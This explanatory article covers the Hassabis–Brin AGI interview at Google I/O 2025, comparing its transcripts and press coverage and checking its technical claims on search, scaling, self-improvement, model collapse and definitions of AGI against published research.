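# The Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin interview on AGI at Google I/O 2025

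## The interview and its record

On 20 May 2025 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on stage at Google I/O, Google's annual conference for software developers, in Mountain View, California. They spoke for about half an hour about how much further AI models could improve, what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means and when it might arrive. AGI is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though people in the field disagree about how demanding that standard should be. Near the end, Brin predicted that AGI would arrive before 2030, and Hassabis predicted just after.

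Hassabis co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups, Google Brain, in 2023, according to Fast Company's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026). In May 2025 Hassabis was chief executive of the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, and had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced changes at the laboratory in August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

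Brin founded Google with Larry Page. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work*, reports that Brin retired in 2019 intending to study physics in cafés and soon regretted it. By 2025 he was back at the company, working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Kantrowitz hosts the Big Technology Podcast and publishes the Big Technology newsletter.

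Google had planned the session for Hassabis alone, and its event page invited developers to hear him and Kantrowitz but did not mention Brin. Kantrowitz (2025) wrote the day after the interview, in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, that he had just put on his microphone when Brin walked in. Brin joked on stage that Hassabis had tolerated him "crashing" the talk.

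Big Technology Podcast released the 31-minute episode *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis + Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin* (2025) on 21 May. Google released the video, *Demis Hassabis on the frontiers of AI* (2025), on its Google for Developers channel a day later. The video's description mentions Brin in its first sentence but leaves him out of its list of speakers. A week after the event, the Google executive James Manyika named all three men in *Highlights from the Dialogues stage at I/O 2025* (2025).

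The interview has two transcripts. Kantrowitz published one on 21 May, lightly edited for length and clarity. Non-subscribers can read only about the first half, which ends at a question about Brin's return to Google. The Singju Post, a website that posts transcripts of talks, has an unofficial full transcript. It keeps most of the hesitations and repetitions and contains obvious mishearings, such as "VO3" for the video model Veo 3.

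### What Google had just announced

The speakers assumed that their audience had watched the keynote that day. In the keynote, Pichai (2025, *Google I/O 2025*) introduced Deep Think, a mode for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel. He also presented Veo 3, which generates video with sound, and described progress on Project Astra, a research prototype of an assistant that can see its user's surroundings through a camera.

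Google also showed smart glasses that run Android XR, its operating system for headsets and eyewear, and give the wearer access to Gemini (Izadi, *A new look at how Android XR will bring Gemini to glasses*). They invited comparison with Google Glass, which Brin had championed. According to Axios' *Google tries smart glasses again* (2025), the first edition of Glass cost $1,500 in 2013, and people often mocked those who wore it. A week before the conference, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms.

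### The conversation in order

Kantrowitz began by asking how much frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) could still improve, and why so many smart people expected the gains to level off. Hassabis replied that existing techniques were still bringing large gains, and that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. They then discussed scaling, which means improving models with known methods by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hassabis and Brin said that progress needed both scaling and new ideas, and Brin guessed that better algorithms would matter more than added computing power. Hassabis expected to need many more data centres, partly to serve users and partly for test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering a question.

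Reasoning models use that power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Hassabis, who calls this "thinking", compared it with DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which played far better when they searched through possible moves than when they played their first idea. He added that thinking about the real world requires a world model, an internal model of how the surroundings behave, which a system can use to predict and plan. Errors in that model, he said, can build up over a long plan. Asked whether Deep Think was one of the missing breakthroughs, Hassabis called it "maybe part of one". He said AI systems could not yet propose an important mathematical conjecture or a new theory in physics.

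Hassabis said that an AGI should be able to do whatever the human brain has been shown to do, including the work of Einstein and Mozart. Brin supposed that one company or country would reach AGI first and that others would follow. Hassabis wanted the first AGI systems to be reliable and safe. He thought that an AGI would have to understand emotion, but that its designers could choose whether it should imitate emotion.

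Kantrowitz then asked whether AlphaEvolve was an attempt to start an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway growth in AI abilities. Hassabis answered, "No, not an uncontrolled one." He agreed that progress might speed up if someone found a self-improvement loop, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. But he said DeepMind had seen such loops work only in narrow settings such as board games.

Brin said he had come back because no computer scientist should be retired at such a moment. He spent most days near the teams that train Gemini's text models, closely involved in the technical details. The conversation then turned to agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, and why Google often demonstrates them through a camera. Hassabis said that a useful assistant has to go around with its user and understand the physical setting, and that robots need the same understanding. He thought software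 had held robotics back more than hardware had.

Brin admitted that he had made many mistakes with Google Glass and had known nothing about consumer electronics supply chains. Hassabis thought an AI assistant would give people the reason to wear smart glasses that they had previously lacked. The next question was whether video models would get worse as they trained on a web full of AI-made material, a problem known as model collapse. Hassabis did not expect serious trouble, because Google could use SynthID, an invisible watermark, to filter out its own output.

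With four minutes left, Kantrowitz announced four quick questions. He first asked what the web will look like in ten years. Brin replied that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to know what the world would look like by then, let alone the web. Hassabis said the web could change a good deal within a few years to suit AI agents, which may not need pages laid out for human eyes. The question about AGI and 2030 came next.

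Kantrowitz also asked whether they would hire someone who had used AI in a job interview. Hassabis said probably not with the tools of 2025, then settled on "it depends". Neither he nor Brin had ever had a job interview, and Brin felt it would be hypocritical to judge how others handled theirs.

The last question was about a post in which Hassabis had written that going from nature to simulation at the press of a button "does make you wonder". Some headlines took this to mean that he believed we live in a simulation. He rejected the version of that idea made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an advanced civilisation runs our world on its computers. He does think that information theory underlies physics and that the universe is in that sense computational, and he found it telling that AI systems can model real structures in nature. He gave no further argument, saying he could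 not answer in a minute and might write a paper on it.

Brin said that if we live in a simulation, then by the same argument so does whoever runs it, and so on upwards, so one must accept either an endless stack of simulations or some reason for the series to stop. Pressed for a best guess, he said that the usual picture relies on a simulator with desires and a consciousness like ours, and that people are badly equipped to reason about a level above their own.

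### Where the two transcripts differ

Most of Kantrowitz's cuts are harmless, but some alter what Hassabis appears to have said. The clearest case is a passage about typical human intelligence, Hassabis's name for a lower standard than AGI. He describes it as what "90% of humans can do" in The Singju Post's version, but as what 90% of humans cannot do in Kantrowitz's. "Can" is almost certainly right, because something 90% of humans cannot do would be a rare talent, and because Hassabis spoke of what "the typical individual human could do" when he covered the same subject the next day on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork (*Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future*, 2025).

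Hassabis imagined that developers might use the first safe AGI systems to produce many others with safe architectures, in the full transcript "sort of provably underneath them". The word "provably" also matters because it changes his remark from a hope for sound design to a suggestion that someone could prove the design safe, a much stronger claim even with "sort of" in front. The technology news site VentureBeat included "provably" in its quotation of the sentence, which differs slightly from both transcripts.

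Two other cuts removed parts of what Hassabis said about scaling and reasoning. Kantrowitz asked whether most of Google's improvement came from bigger data centres, and whether a world "wallpapered" with them was Hassabis's vision. In the full transcript, Hassabis starts his reply with "Well, no" before granting that Google will need many more. The edited version drops the "no", which could answer either half of the question, and keeps only the call for more data centres. After describing how much thinking helped in chess and Go, Hassabis also said that the gains in the real world could be "potentially even bigger". Kantrowitz cut that prediction but kept the comparison with the real world.

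The editing also made Hassabis sound surer. On stage he said "I think" when he put AGI on a scale of five to ten years, but the edited transcript omits those words. It also shortens his comment on truly inventive AI systems from "I think they're coming" to "They're coming." The full transcript is therefore the better source for quoting him on dates. However, only the edited version includes Kantrowitz's question on whether scale was still "the star" of AI progress, and it correctly records a remark by Brin about Go that the full transcript garbles.

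The weak point of the full transcript is its labelling of speakers. At several places where another account names the speaker of a remark, the two disagree:

| Remark | Speaker in the full transcript | Speaker in another account |
|---|---|---|
| A model can use tools or other AIs while it thinks | Brin | Hassabis, in Kantrowitz |
| Reply about a picture of a frying pan | Brin | Hassabis, in Kantrowitz |
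| "Stop sandbagging" | Hassabis | Brin, in VentureBeat and Hard Fork |

The frying-pan reply must belong to Hassabis, because Kantrowitz was asking about a picture Hassabis had posted. "Sandbagging" means holding back on purpose, here by giving a later date than one expects. The joke makes sense only from Brin, who gave the earlier date, and Hassabis did not object when a host of Hard Fork told him that Brin had accused him of sandbagging. The remark on tools is harder to attribute. It directly follows a point Brin made, and only the recording can show whether Hassabis broke in. The uncertainty matters little, since neither man disputed the remark.

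### How the press reported it

Much of the coverage was about smart glasses. TechRadar's *‘I made a lot of mistakes with Google Glass’* (2025) and Engadget's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin admits to 'mistakes' over Google Glass* both led with Brin's admission that he had made mistakes with Google Glass, as did a CNBC report that survives in a repost, Newsio's *Sergey Brin points to where Google Glasses failed* (2025). CNBC's reporter credited Brin with the closing line that polishing the product before staging a stunt was the "smart move", but Hassabis says it in the full transcript.

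Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* begins with the predicted dates. It reports that Brin chose "just before" 2030, but in the full transcript he says only "before", which could mean a much earlier year. Axios also credits Hassabis with the joke that Brin only has to ask for AGI while Hassabis has to deliver it. The transcript has "I can ask for it. He needs to deliver it", which fits Brin as the speaker, though the joke means the same either way.

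VentureBeat interpreted the interview more than other outlets did. Its article describes a "philosophical divide" in which Brin chases scale and wants to be first, while Hassabis warns against overreach. As evidence, it reports that Brin answered "before" without hesitation. But Brin treated the choice as a close call. According to The Singju Post, he first repeated the year, said "boy" and complained that Kantrowitz had put the question "on that fine line".

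Brin was the one who guessed that algorithms would matter more than computing power, and VentureBeat quotes him saying so, so the rest of the talk does not support the idea that he was the champion of scale either. The article's best evidence is his statement that Google fully intends Gemini to be "the very first AGI". He said this as an aside in a sentence that began by denying that he had come back because of the race, and VentureBeat left out the denial. It also called the remark a confident prediction, although Brin had stated an intention.

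Hassabis and Brin differed in emphasis. Hassabis called the hype about AGI overblown and asked for an agreed definition, and Brin did neither. Part of the contrast comes from the questions they got, because Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about the meaning of AGI but asked Brin whether one company would win and whether the race had drawn him back. When Hard Fork's hosts asked Hassabis the next day what Brin was seeing that he was not, he began by saying that there "wasn't that much difference" between their dates for AGI.

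## Claims that published experiments can check

Much of the interview was forecast or opinion, but four of its technical claims concern things researchers have measured: how much thinking improves a model, whether better algorithms matter more than computing power, whether AI can improve itself, and whether training on AI-generated data makes models worse.

### Thinking in chess and Go

Hassabis said that DeepMind had versions of AlphaGo and AlphaZero "with the thinking turned off", which played at "maybe like master level". He said that turning the thinking on added roughly 600 Elo points or more. Brin added that, as he recalled, matching the full Go system without thinking would take 5,000 times as much training.

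AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, and AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, each combine a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network assigns every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. With the search, or "thinking", turned off, the program plays the most probable move. With it on, the program runs simulations from the current position, favoring moves that the network rates as probable, that have scored well so far or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the average score of every move that led there. The program then plays the move it has explored most, so it can reject the move the network rated most probable if the search finds a strong reply.

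Elo is a rating scale on which only differences matter. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a gap of 600 points, 10^(−1.5) is about 0.032, so E is 1/1.032, or about 97%.

In Go the gap was much larger than 600. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports ratings of 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 for the full program with five seconds per move. By the formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison in chess, from a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on the same ideas.

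| Program | Game | First move only | With search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

The two studies used separate scales, so only the gaps are comparable. Hassabis's figure fits chess well, though the chess programs had only 400 simulations per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in its 2017 matches. They also point out that frequent draws compress chess ratings at high levels, which helps explain why the gap in Go is much wider.

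"Master level" is a fair description of AlphaGo Zero's network. It was rated just below the complete 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. The first AlphaGo's network was weaker, at about 3 dan amateur according to *AlphaGo tutorial slides*.

Training can replace part of the search done during play. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on 15 billion evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish, and it reached a rating of 2,299 in their tournament without searching. That is 522 points above AlphaZero's policy network alone and 171 below AlphaZero with search. But Stockfish had already done the searching, and producing its evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computation.

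Brin's figure of 5,000 has no known published source. The number does appear in the AlphaZero paper, but as the number of chips that generated practice games. In the nearest published test, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo, or let a model keep the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search.

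Nobody has shown that Go follows the slope Jones found in Hex. If it did, closing AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points would take about 18,000 times more training, while closing a gap of 600 points would take only 16 times more. Brin's figure is therefore believable for Go, but it cannot apply to the 600-point gap Hassabis gave. Training alone might also have done better than AlphaGo Zero suggests. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extrapolates from Connect Four and Pentago to estimate that DeepMind's networks may have been up to 100 times too small for the training they received.

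### Thinking in language models

Hassabis thought the gains outside games could be even bigger. However, games suit search unusually well because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won. A language model often has no exact way to predict what follows a step or to judge the final result.

Deep Think generates many ideas at once and revises or combines them before it answers, according to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). Google trained it to make use of this longer reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. One version spent hours on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and reached the gold-medal standard. The faster version that Google released to subscribers reached bronze. This suggests that more time helps, but the versions may also have differed in other ways.

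Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate how the gains from more thinking at the time of answering compare with those from more reinforcement learning. Using 100 times more computing power to answer often raised a benchmark score from about 20% to 80%, while the same rise from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times more. However, the developer pays for the extra thinking every time the model is used, but for training only once.

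Estimates of how much extra training would match the gain from thinking differ widely. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on three sets of science and mathematics questions as they would have from 10 times more pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In Latent Space's podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the hosts compared the effect to making a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. Brin's figure falls in that range, but he was talking about Go, and the hosts cited no experiment for theirs.

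The most useful recent test, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave five low-cost reasoning models 350 tasks. On the programming tasks, each model wrote two solutions, and the researchers kept the one that passed more of the problem's sample tests. Average accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points, and no model failed a problem that its first solution had solved. When each model instead wrote three solutions and chose among them itself, accuracy fell by 8.6 points, mainly because the model often failed to return a choice. Keeping a finished solution in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points.

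Judging between three answers raised the mathematics score by 4 points. Drafting several plans before acting lowered the average score by more than 4 points on tasks that required a series of actions in apps, although some of the models often failed before they could carry out any plan. Even with extra thinking, the best small model in mathematics was less accurate than Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, was when answering once. The small model also cost more at normal prices.

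Extra thinking can also stop helping. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that once a model has solved the easy problems, solving each additional one through parallel attempts often takes exponentially more computing power. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that overthinking becomes harmful at about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones.

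Developers have nevertheless kept increasing thinking time. *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides (Brown, 2026), shows it growing from seconds in OpenAI's first reasoning model to days or weeks in the systems of 2026. So Hassabis was right that thinking would bring large gains. The case for gains even larger than in Go is weaker and depends heavily on whether something can check the answers.

### Algorithms against computing power

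Brin based his guess about algorithms on the n-body problem, the task of calculating how many objects move under one another's gravity.

The direct method calculates the gravitational pull between every pair of bodies. For N bodies that takes N(N−1)/2 calculations at each step, or about 500 billion for a million bodies. In 1986 Josh Barnes and Piet Hut published a method that treats a distant cluster as a single mass, which reduces the number of calculations to roughly N log N, or about 20 million. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would need 29 years to match this 25,000-fold reduction. These counts ignore the extra work in each step of the Barnes-Hut method, so the real speedup is smaller. The reduction also depends on the number of bodies, and for a thousand it is only about 50-fold.

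Brin was right about the history but picked a favourable example. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed 113 families of algorithms and found that about half had improved little or not at all. The median family had improved less than hardware on moderate-sized problems and more than hardware on very large ones.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in language models by how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates, which imply that this requirement halves every six to eight months, a three- to fourfold gain a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, so on these figures it was growing slightly faster than algorithms were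 improving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) also found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that growth in computing power contributed more to performance from 2012 to 2023 than better algorithms did.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the least computing power any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. That measure strongly supports Brin, but catching up is a different task from advancing the frontier, partly because later developers can train on the output of stronger models.

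Progress from better algorithms is hard to separate from progress from more computing power. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes improvements that help models of any size from those that help only with a lot of computing power. To test this distinction, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed known improvements from small models one at a time. Together, those improvements explained less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

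The researchers could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold only by considering larger models. Most of it came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. The n-body problem is therefore a better analogy than Brin's use of it suggests, because there too the clever method is most useful to someone who can run a huge calculation. But this dependence on computing power also means that much of the progress credited to algorithms would have been worth little without the hardware, so the evidence does not support ranking algorithms first.

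### AlphaEvolve and the self-improvement loop

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a system of the same name that uses an evolutionary process to search for better programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores any version automatically. Gemini models receive some earlier versions with their scores and propose changes. AlphaEvolve runs the new programs, scores them and keeps promising ones as starting points for the next round.

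Google used one of AlphaEvolve's results to assign jobs to machines in its data centres, and recovered on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Another result made a key calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice.

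Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, the cut in Gemini's training time makes this a self-improvement loop, though a weak one. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of this size, and Novikov and colleagues say one turn of the loop takes months. People also had to choose each problem and write its test. Hassabis called the system "an interesting first experiment" in combining evolutionary programming with the latest models, and wanted to see many more such combinations.

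The strong self-improvement loops Hassabis knew of came from games. AlphaZero's search finds better moves than its network does, so the network is trained to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that it overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours. Hassabis's "less than 24 hours" is therefore correct, but his "any two-player game" goes beyond the three games they tested.

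Brown explained on the Latent Space podcast why the recipe does not carry over directly to mathematics. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, playing against oneself leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Mathematics has no such target, and Brown expected the same kind of self-play to produce "really weird behavior" there.

By late 2026, laboratories were also using AI to improve AI by having their models write code and help with research. This goes beyond improving a program against a fixed test, but people still direct the work, whereas AlphaZero ran its self-improvement loop by itself. Hassabis's remark that it "remains to be seen" whether self-improvement can work outside games was fair in May 2025, and AI's help with research has not settled the question.

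### Training on AI-made data

Hassabis did not see model collapse as a big problem, and cited AlphaFold as evidence that a model can learn from AI-made data. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said there was not enough experimental data for the final system, so DeepMind built an earlier version that predicted "about a million protein structures". DeepMind then added the 300,000 to 400,000 most confident predictions to the training data.

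The method is real, but one of the numbers does not match the published account. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe predicting structures for about 350,000 varied protein sequences, not a million. They filtered out low-confidence parts and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these predictions and experimental structures, which improved accuracy considerably. Hassabis seems to have remembered the size of the final set correctly but placed the selection after the predictions, although most of it happened before them.

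Model collapse happens when each generation of a model learns mainly from the output of the one before. Rare content disappears first. Something that appears in one text out of a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand texts, and a model trained on that sample cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by training a small language model on Wikipedia articles and each successor on its predecessor's text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was minor.

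Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that model collapse depends on whether AI-made data replaces the real data or is added to it. In a simple mathematical model, the error grows with every generation if the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its initial value if the data accumulates. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same pattern.

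This supports Hassabis, since a developer can keep its old human-made data and choose carefully what to add. But AlphaFold is a favourable case, because its training was based on laboratory measurements and it could estimate its own errors, which is harder for a model writing essays. Filtering with SynthID also misses material from generators that do not use the watermark.

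## What Hassabis meant by AGI, and what AI systems have done since

In The Singju Post's transcript, Hassabis distinguishes two standards that he thought people were confusing. The first is typical human intelligence, meaning what about 90% of people can do, which he expected to matter a great deal for the economy and for products. The second is AGI, which he called "a more theoretical construct". An AGI must match the whole range of things people have achieved with the human brain's architecture, including the work of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. He chose the brain as the yardstick because it is the only evidence anyone has that general intelligence is possible.

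Hassabis's answers on stage imply four tests for AGI. It should be so consistent that a team of experts would need a couple of months to find an obvious hole in it, whereas anyone could find one in the systems of 2025 within minutes. It should be capable of true invention, which means posing a conjecture or theory as well as solving one. It needs an accurate world model, and it must understand its physical surroundings well enough to be useful in them.

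### The objection that no human would pass

In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview at Davos in January 2026, Kantrowitz suggested that Hassabis was describing superintelligence, since nobody has both composed like Mozart and done physics like Einstein. Hassabis answered "Of course not", because individual humans had managed each of these things. He reserved the word superintelligence for abilities that no human brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging into weather satellites.

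That reply shows that humans can perform each feat, but not that one human could perform them all. A remark he made at I/O is a better defence: "Not one brain, but the same brain architecture." Nobody lives long enough to master every field, but developers can train one network on the records of every field and run as many copies as they like. It is therefore reasonable to compare the result with humanity's achievements instead of one person's.

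The objection also applies to much lower standards. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose ranking AI systems in each faculty against a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Suppose an AGI only had to beat the median person in all ten. If scores in the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. If they were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between every two faculties, one in 11 would. Most people would fail in both cases, so a standard can exclude most individuals without requiring superintelligence.

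A different weakness of Hassabis's comparison is that he credits the brain's architecture with the work of the best few of the more than 100 billion people ever born. It might then be fair to credit AI with the best of a great many attempts, or with what many systems achieve together. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model.

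### The paper he floated on stage

Hassabis said that he might need to write something about the two standards with Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, who helped coin the term AGI. They do not appear to have published such a paper. Legg co-wrote the framework by Burnell and colleagues, but Hassabis did not.

The two men wrote an essay together in September 2026. It introduced the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that they direct with Manyika, whom Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, identifies as the third author. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the essay defines AGI as a system with every cognitive ability the human brain has, which summarizes Hassabis's definition.

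The framework goes into more detail but sets a lower standard than his. Its most demanding profile is a system in the 99th percentile in every faculty. In a sample of 1,000 adults, ten would be in the top 1% for any given faculty, and probably none would match Mozart. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. They also decided against making creativity a separate faculty because people disagree about how to define and measure it. Google DeepMind's own framework would therefore test related abilities, such as flexible thinking, but not measure invention directly.

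### The missing breakthroughs

Hassabis thought AGI might still need one or two breakthroughs, but he did not list them. When Kantrowitz asked at I/O whether Deep Think was one, Hassabis spoke of invention and more accurate world models. At Davos he instead named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the material a model can take into account at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He still leaned towards thinking that AGI would need one or two big innovations beyond scaling, but he was sure that large general-purpose models would be a key component.

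Continual learning means that a model itself changes as it gains experience. Developers normally fix a chatbot's parameters after training. The chatbot can still look up a fact and use it while the fact is in the context window, but this doesn't change its parameters. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" and that the ability to learn is "almost a defining feature" of AGI. In *How to Build the Future*, an interview released in April 2026, he told Y Combinator's Garry Tan that continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory were still unsolved, and that AGI would probably require all of them.

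*A Definition of AGI* (2025) found a similar gap using a lower standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On its tests, adapted from ones psychologists use on people, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Storing long-term memories was a critical weakness. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

### Invention

AI has advanced further in mathematics since the interview than Hassabis's remarks suggested it would. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the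 method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts described the disproof as the answer to one of her field's two big open problems. OpenAI solved the other at the same time. People had posed both problems long before.

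A result from October comes closer to building a theory. OpenAI's AI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. But Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills had proposed the underlying theory in 1954. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

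AI did not pose the important question or theory itself in any of these cases, and no clear example stands out among the year's other celebrated results. Hassabis had said at Davos, months before these results, that solving any number of Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, would not be enough.

Computers have proposed mathematical conjectures since at least the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced some about networks that mathematicians went on to study. In 2021 researchers presented the Ramanujan Machine, which generates conjectured formulas for constants such as π. At I/O Hassabis asked only for a system that could propose a conjecture, whereas at Davos he asked for a "breakthrough conjecture". That requirement excludes such programs, but it makes the test harder to apply because mathematicians may need years to learn whether a conjecture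 matters.

Solving problems and posing them are also less distinct than he made them sound. Anyone trying to solve a famous problem has to guess at many smaller statements and decide which are worth proving. The results of 2026 are therefore some evidence of invention, though they fall short of the kind he described.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Hassabis proposed a more specific test of invention. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as wanting to train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he added. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* says he made the remark at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on 17 February.

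Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, also gives a cut-off of 1911. But 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives 1901 and says the AI must reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity and other subjects. Hassabis may have used both versions, but the direct quotation supports 1911.

The cut-off year affects how hard the test is. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that, within a small region, gravity has the same effects as acceleration. An AI with the later cut-off would start with these two main ideas behind general relativity, while one with the earlier cut-off would have neither.

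The test would not work on existing frontier models, because their training data already includes relativity. Someone would have to train a new model on the much smaller body of text written before the cut-off. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with a small model trained on roughly 22 billion words of pre-1900 text and period physics. It once generated the conclusion that light "must be composed of disconnected parts", which is close to an idea in quantum theory, but it also produced explanations of particles in terms of steam engines. A model this small might fail for lack of data or computing power, so the attempt provides little evidence about frontier systems.

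A pass would be strong evidence of invention in physics, but it would not be enough for AGI by the standards Hassabis set at I/O, because it would not show that the same system was consistent or could cope with the physical world.

### Consistency

No one appears to have run Hassabis's consistency test as he described it, with a team of experts spending a couple of months looking for flaws. A more practical measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

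The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on almost three in five projects. This is only indirect evidence about consistency, because most people could not do a professional's work in an unfamiliar trade either, and that would not be considered an obvious flaw.

Failures at simple tasks are more relevant. In February 2026, Hassabis said AI systems were still sometimes unable to solve simple mathematics problems, the Asia Business Daily reports. According to Constantin, the DeepMind Institute's launch essay acknowledged in September that they still failed at some basic tasks, but predicted that those gaps would close soon. By Hassabis and his colleagues' own accounts, the test remained unmet. Neither statement shows how long an expert would now need to find a hole in a system's abilities.

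### World models and the physical world

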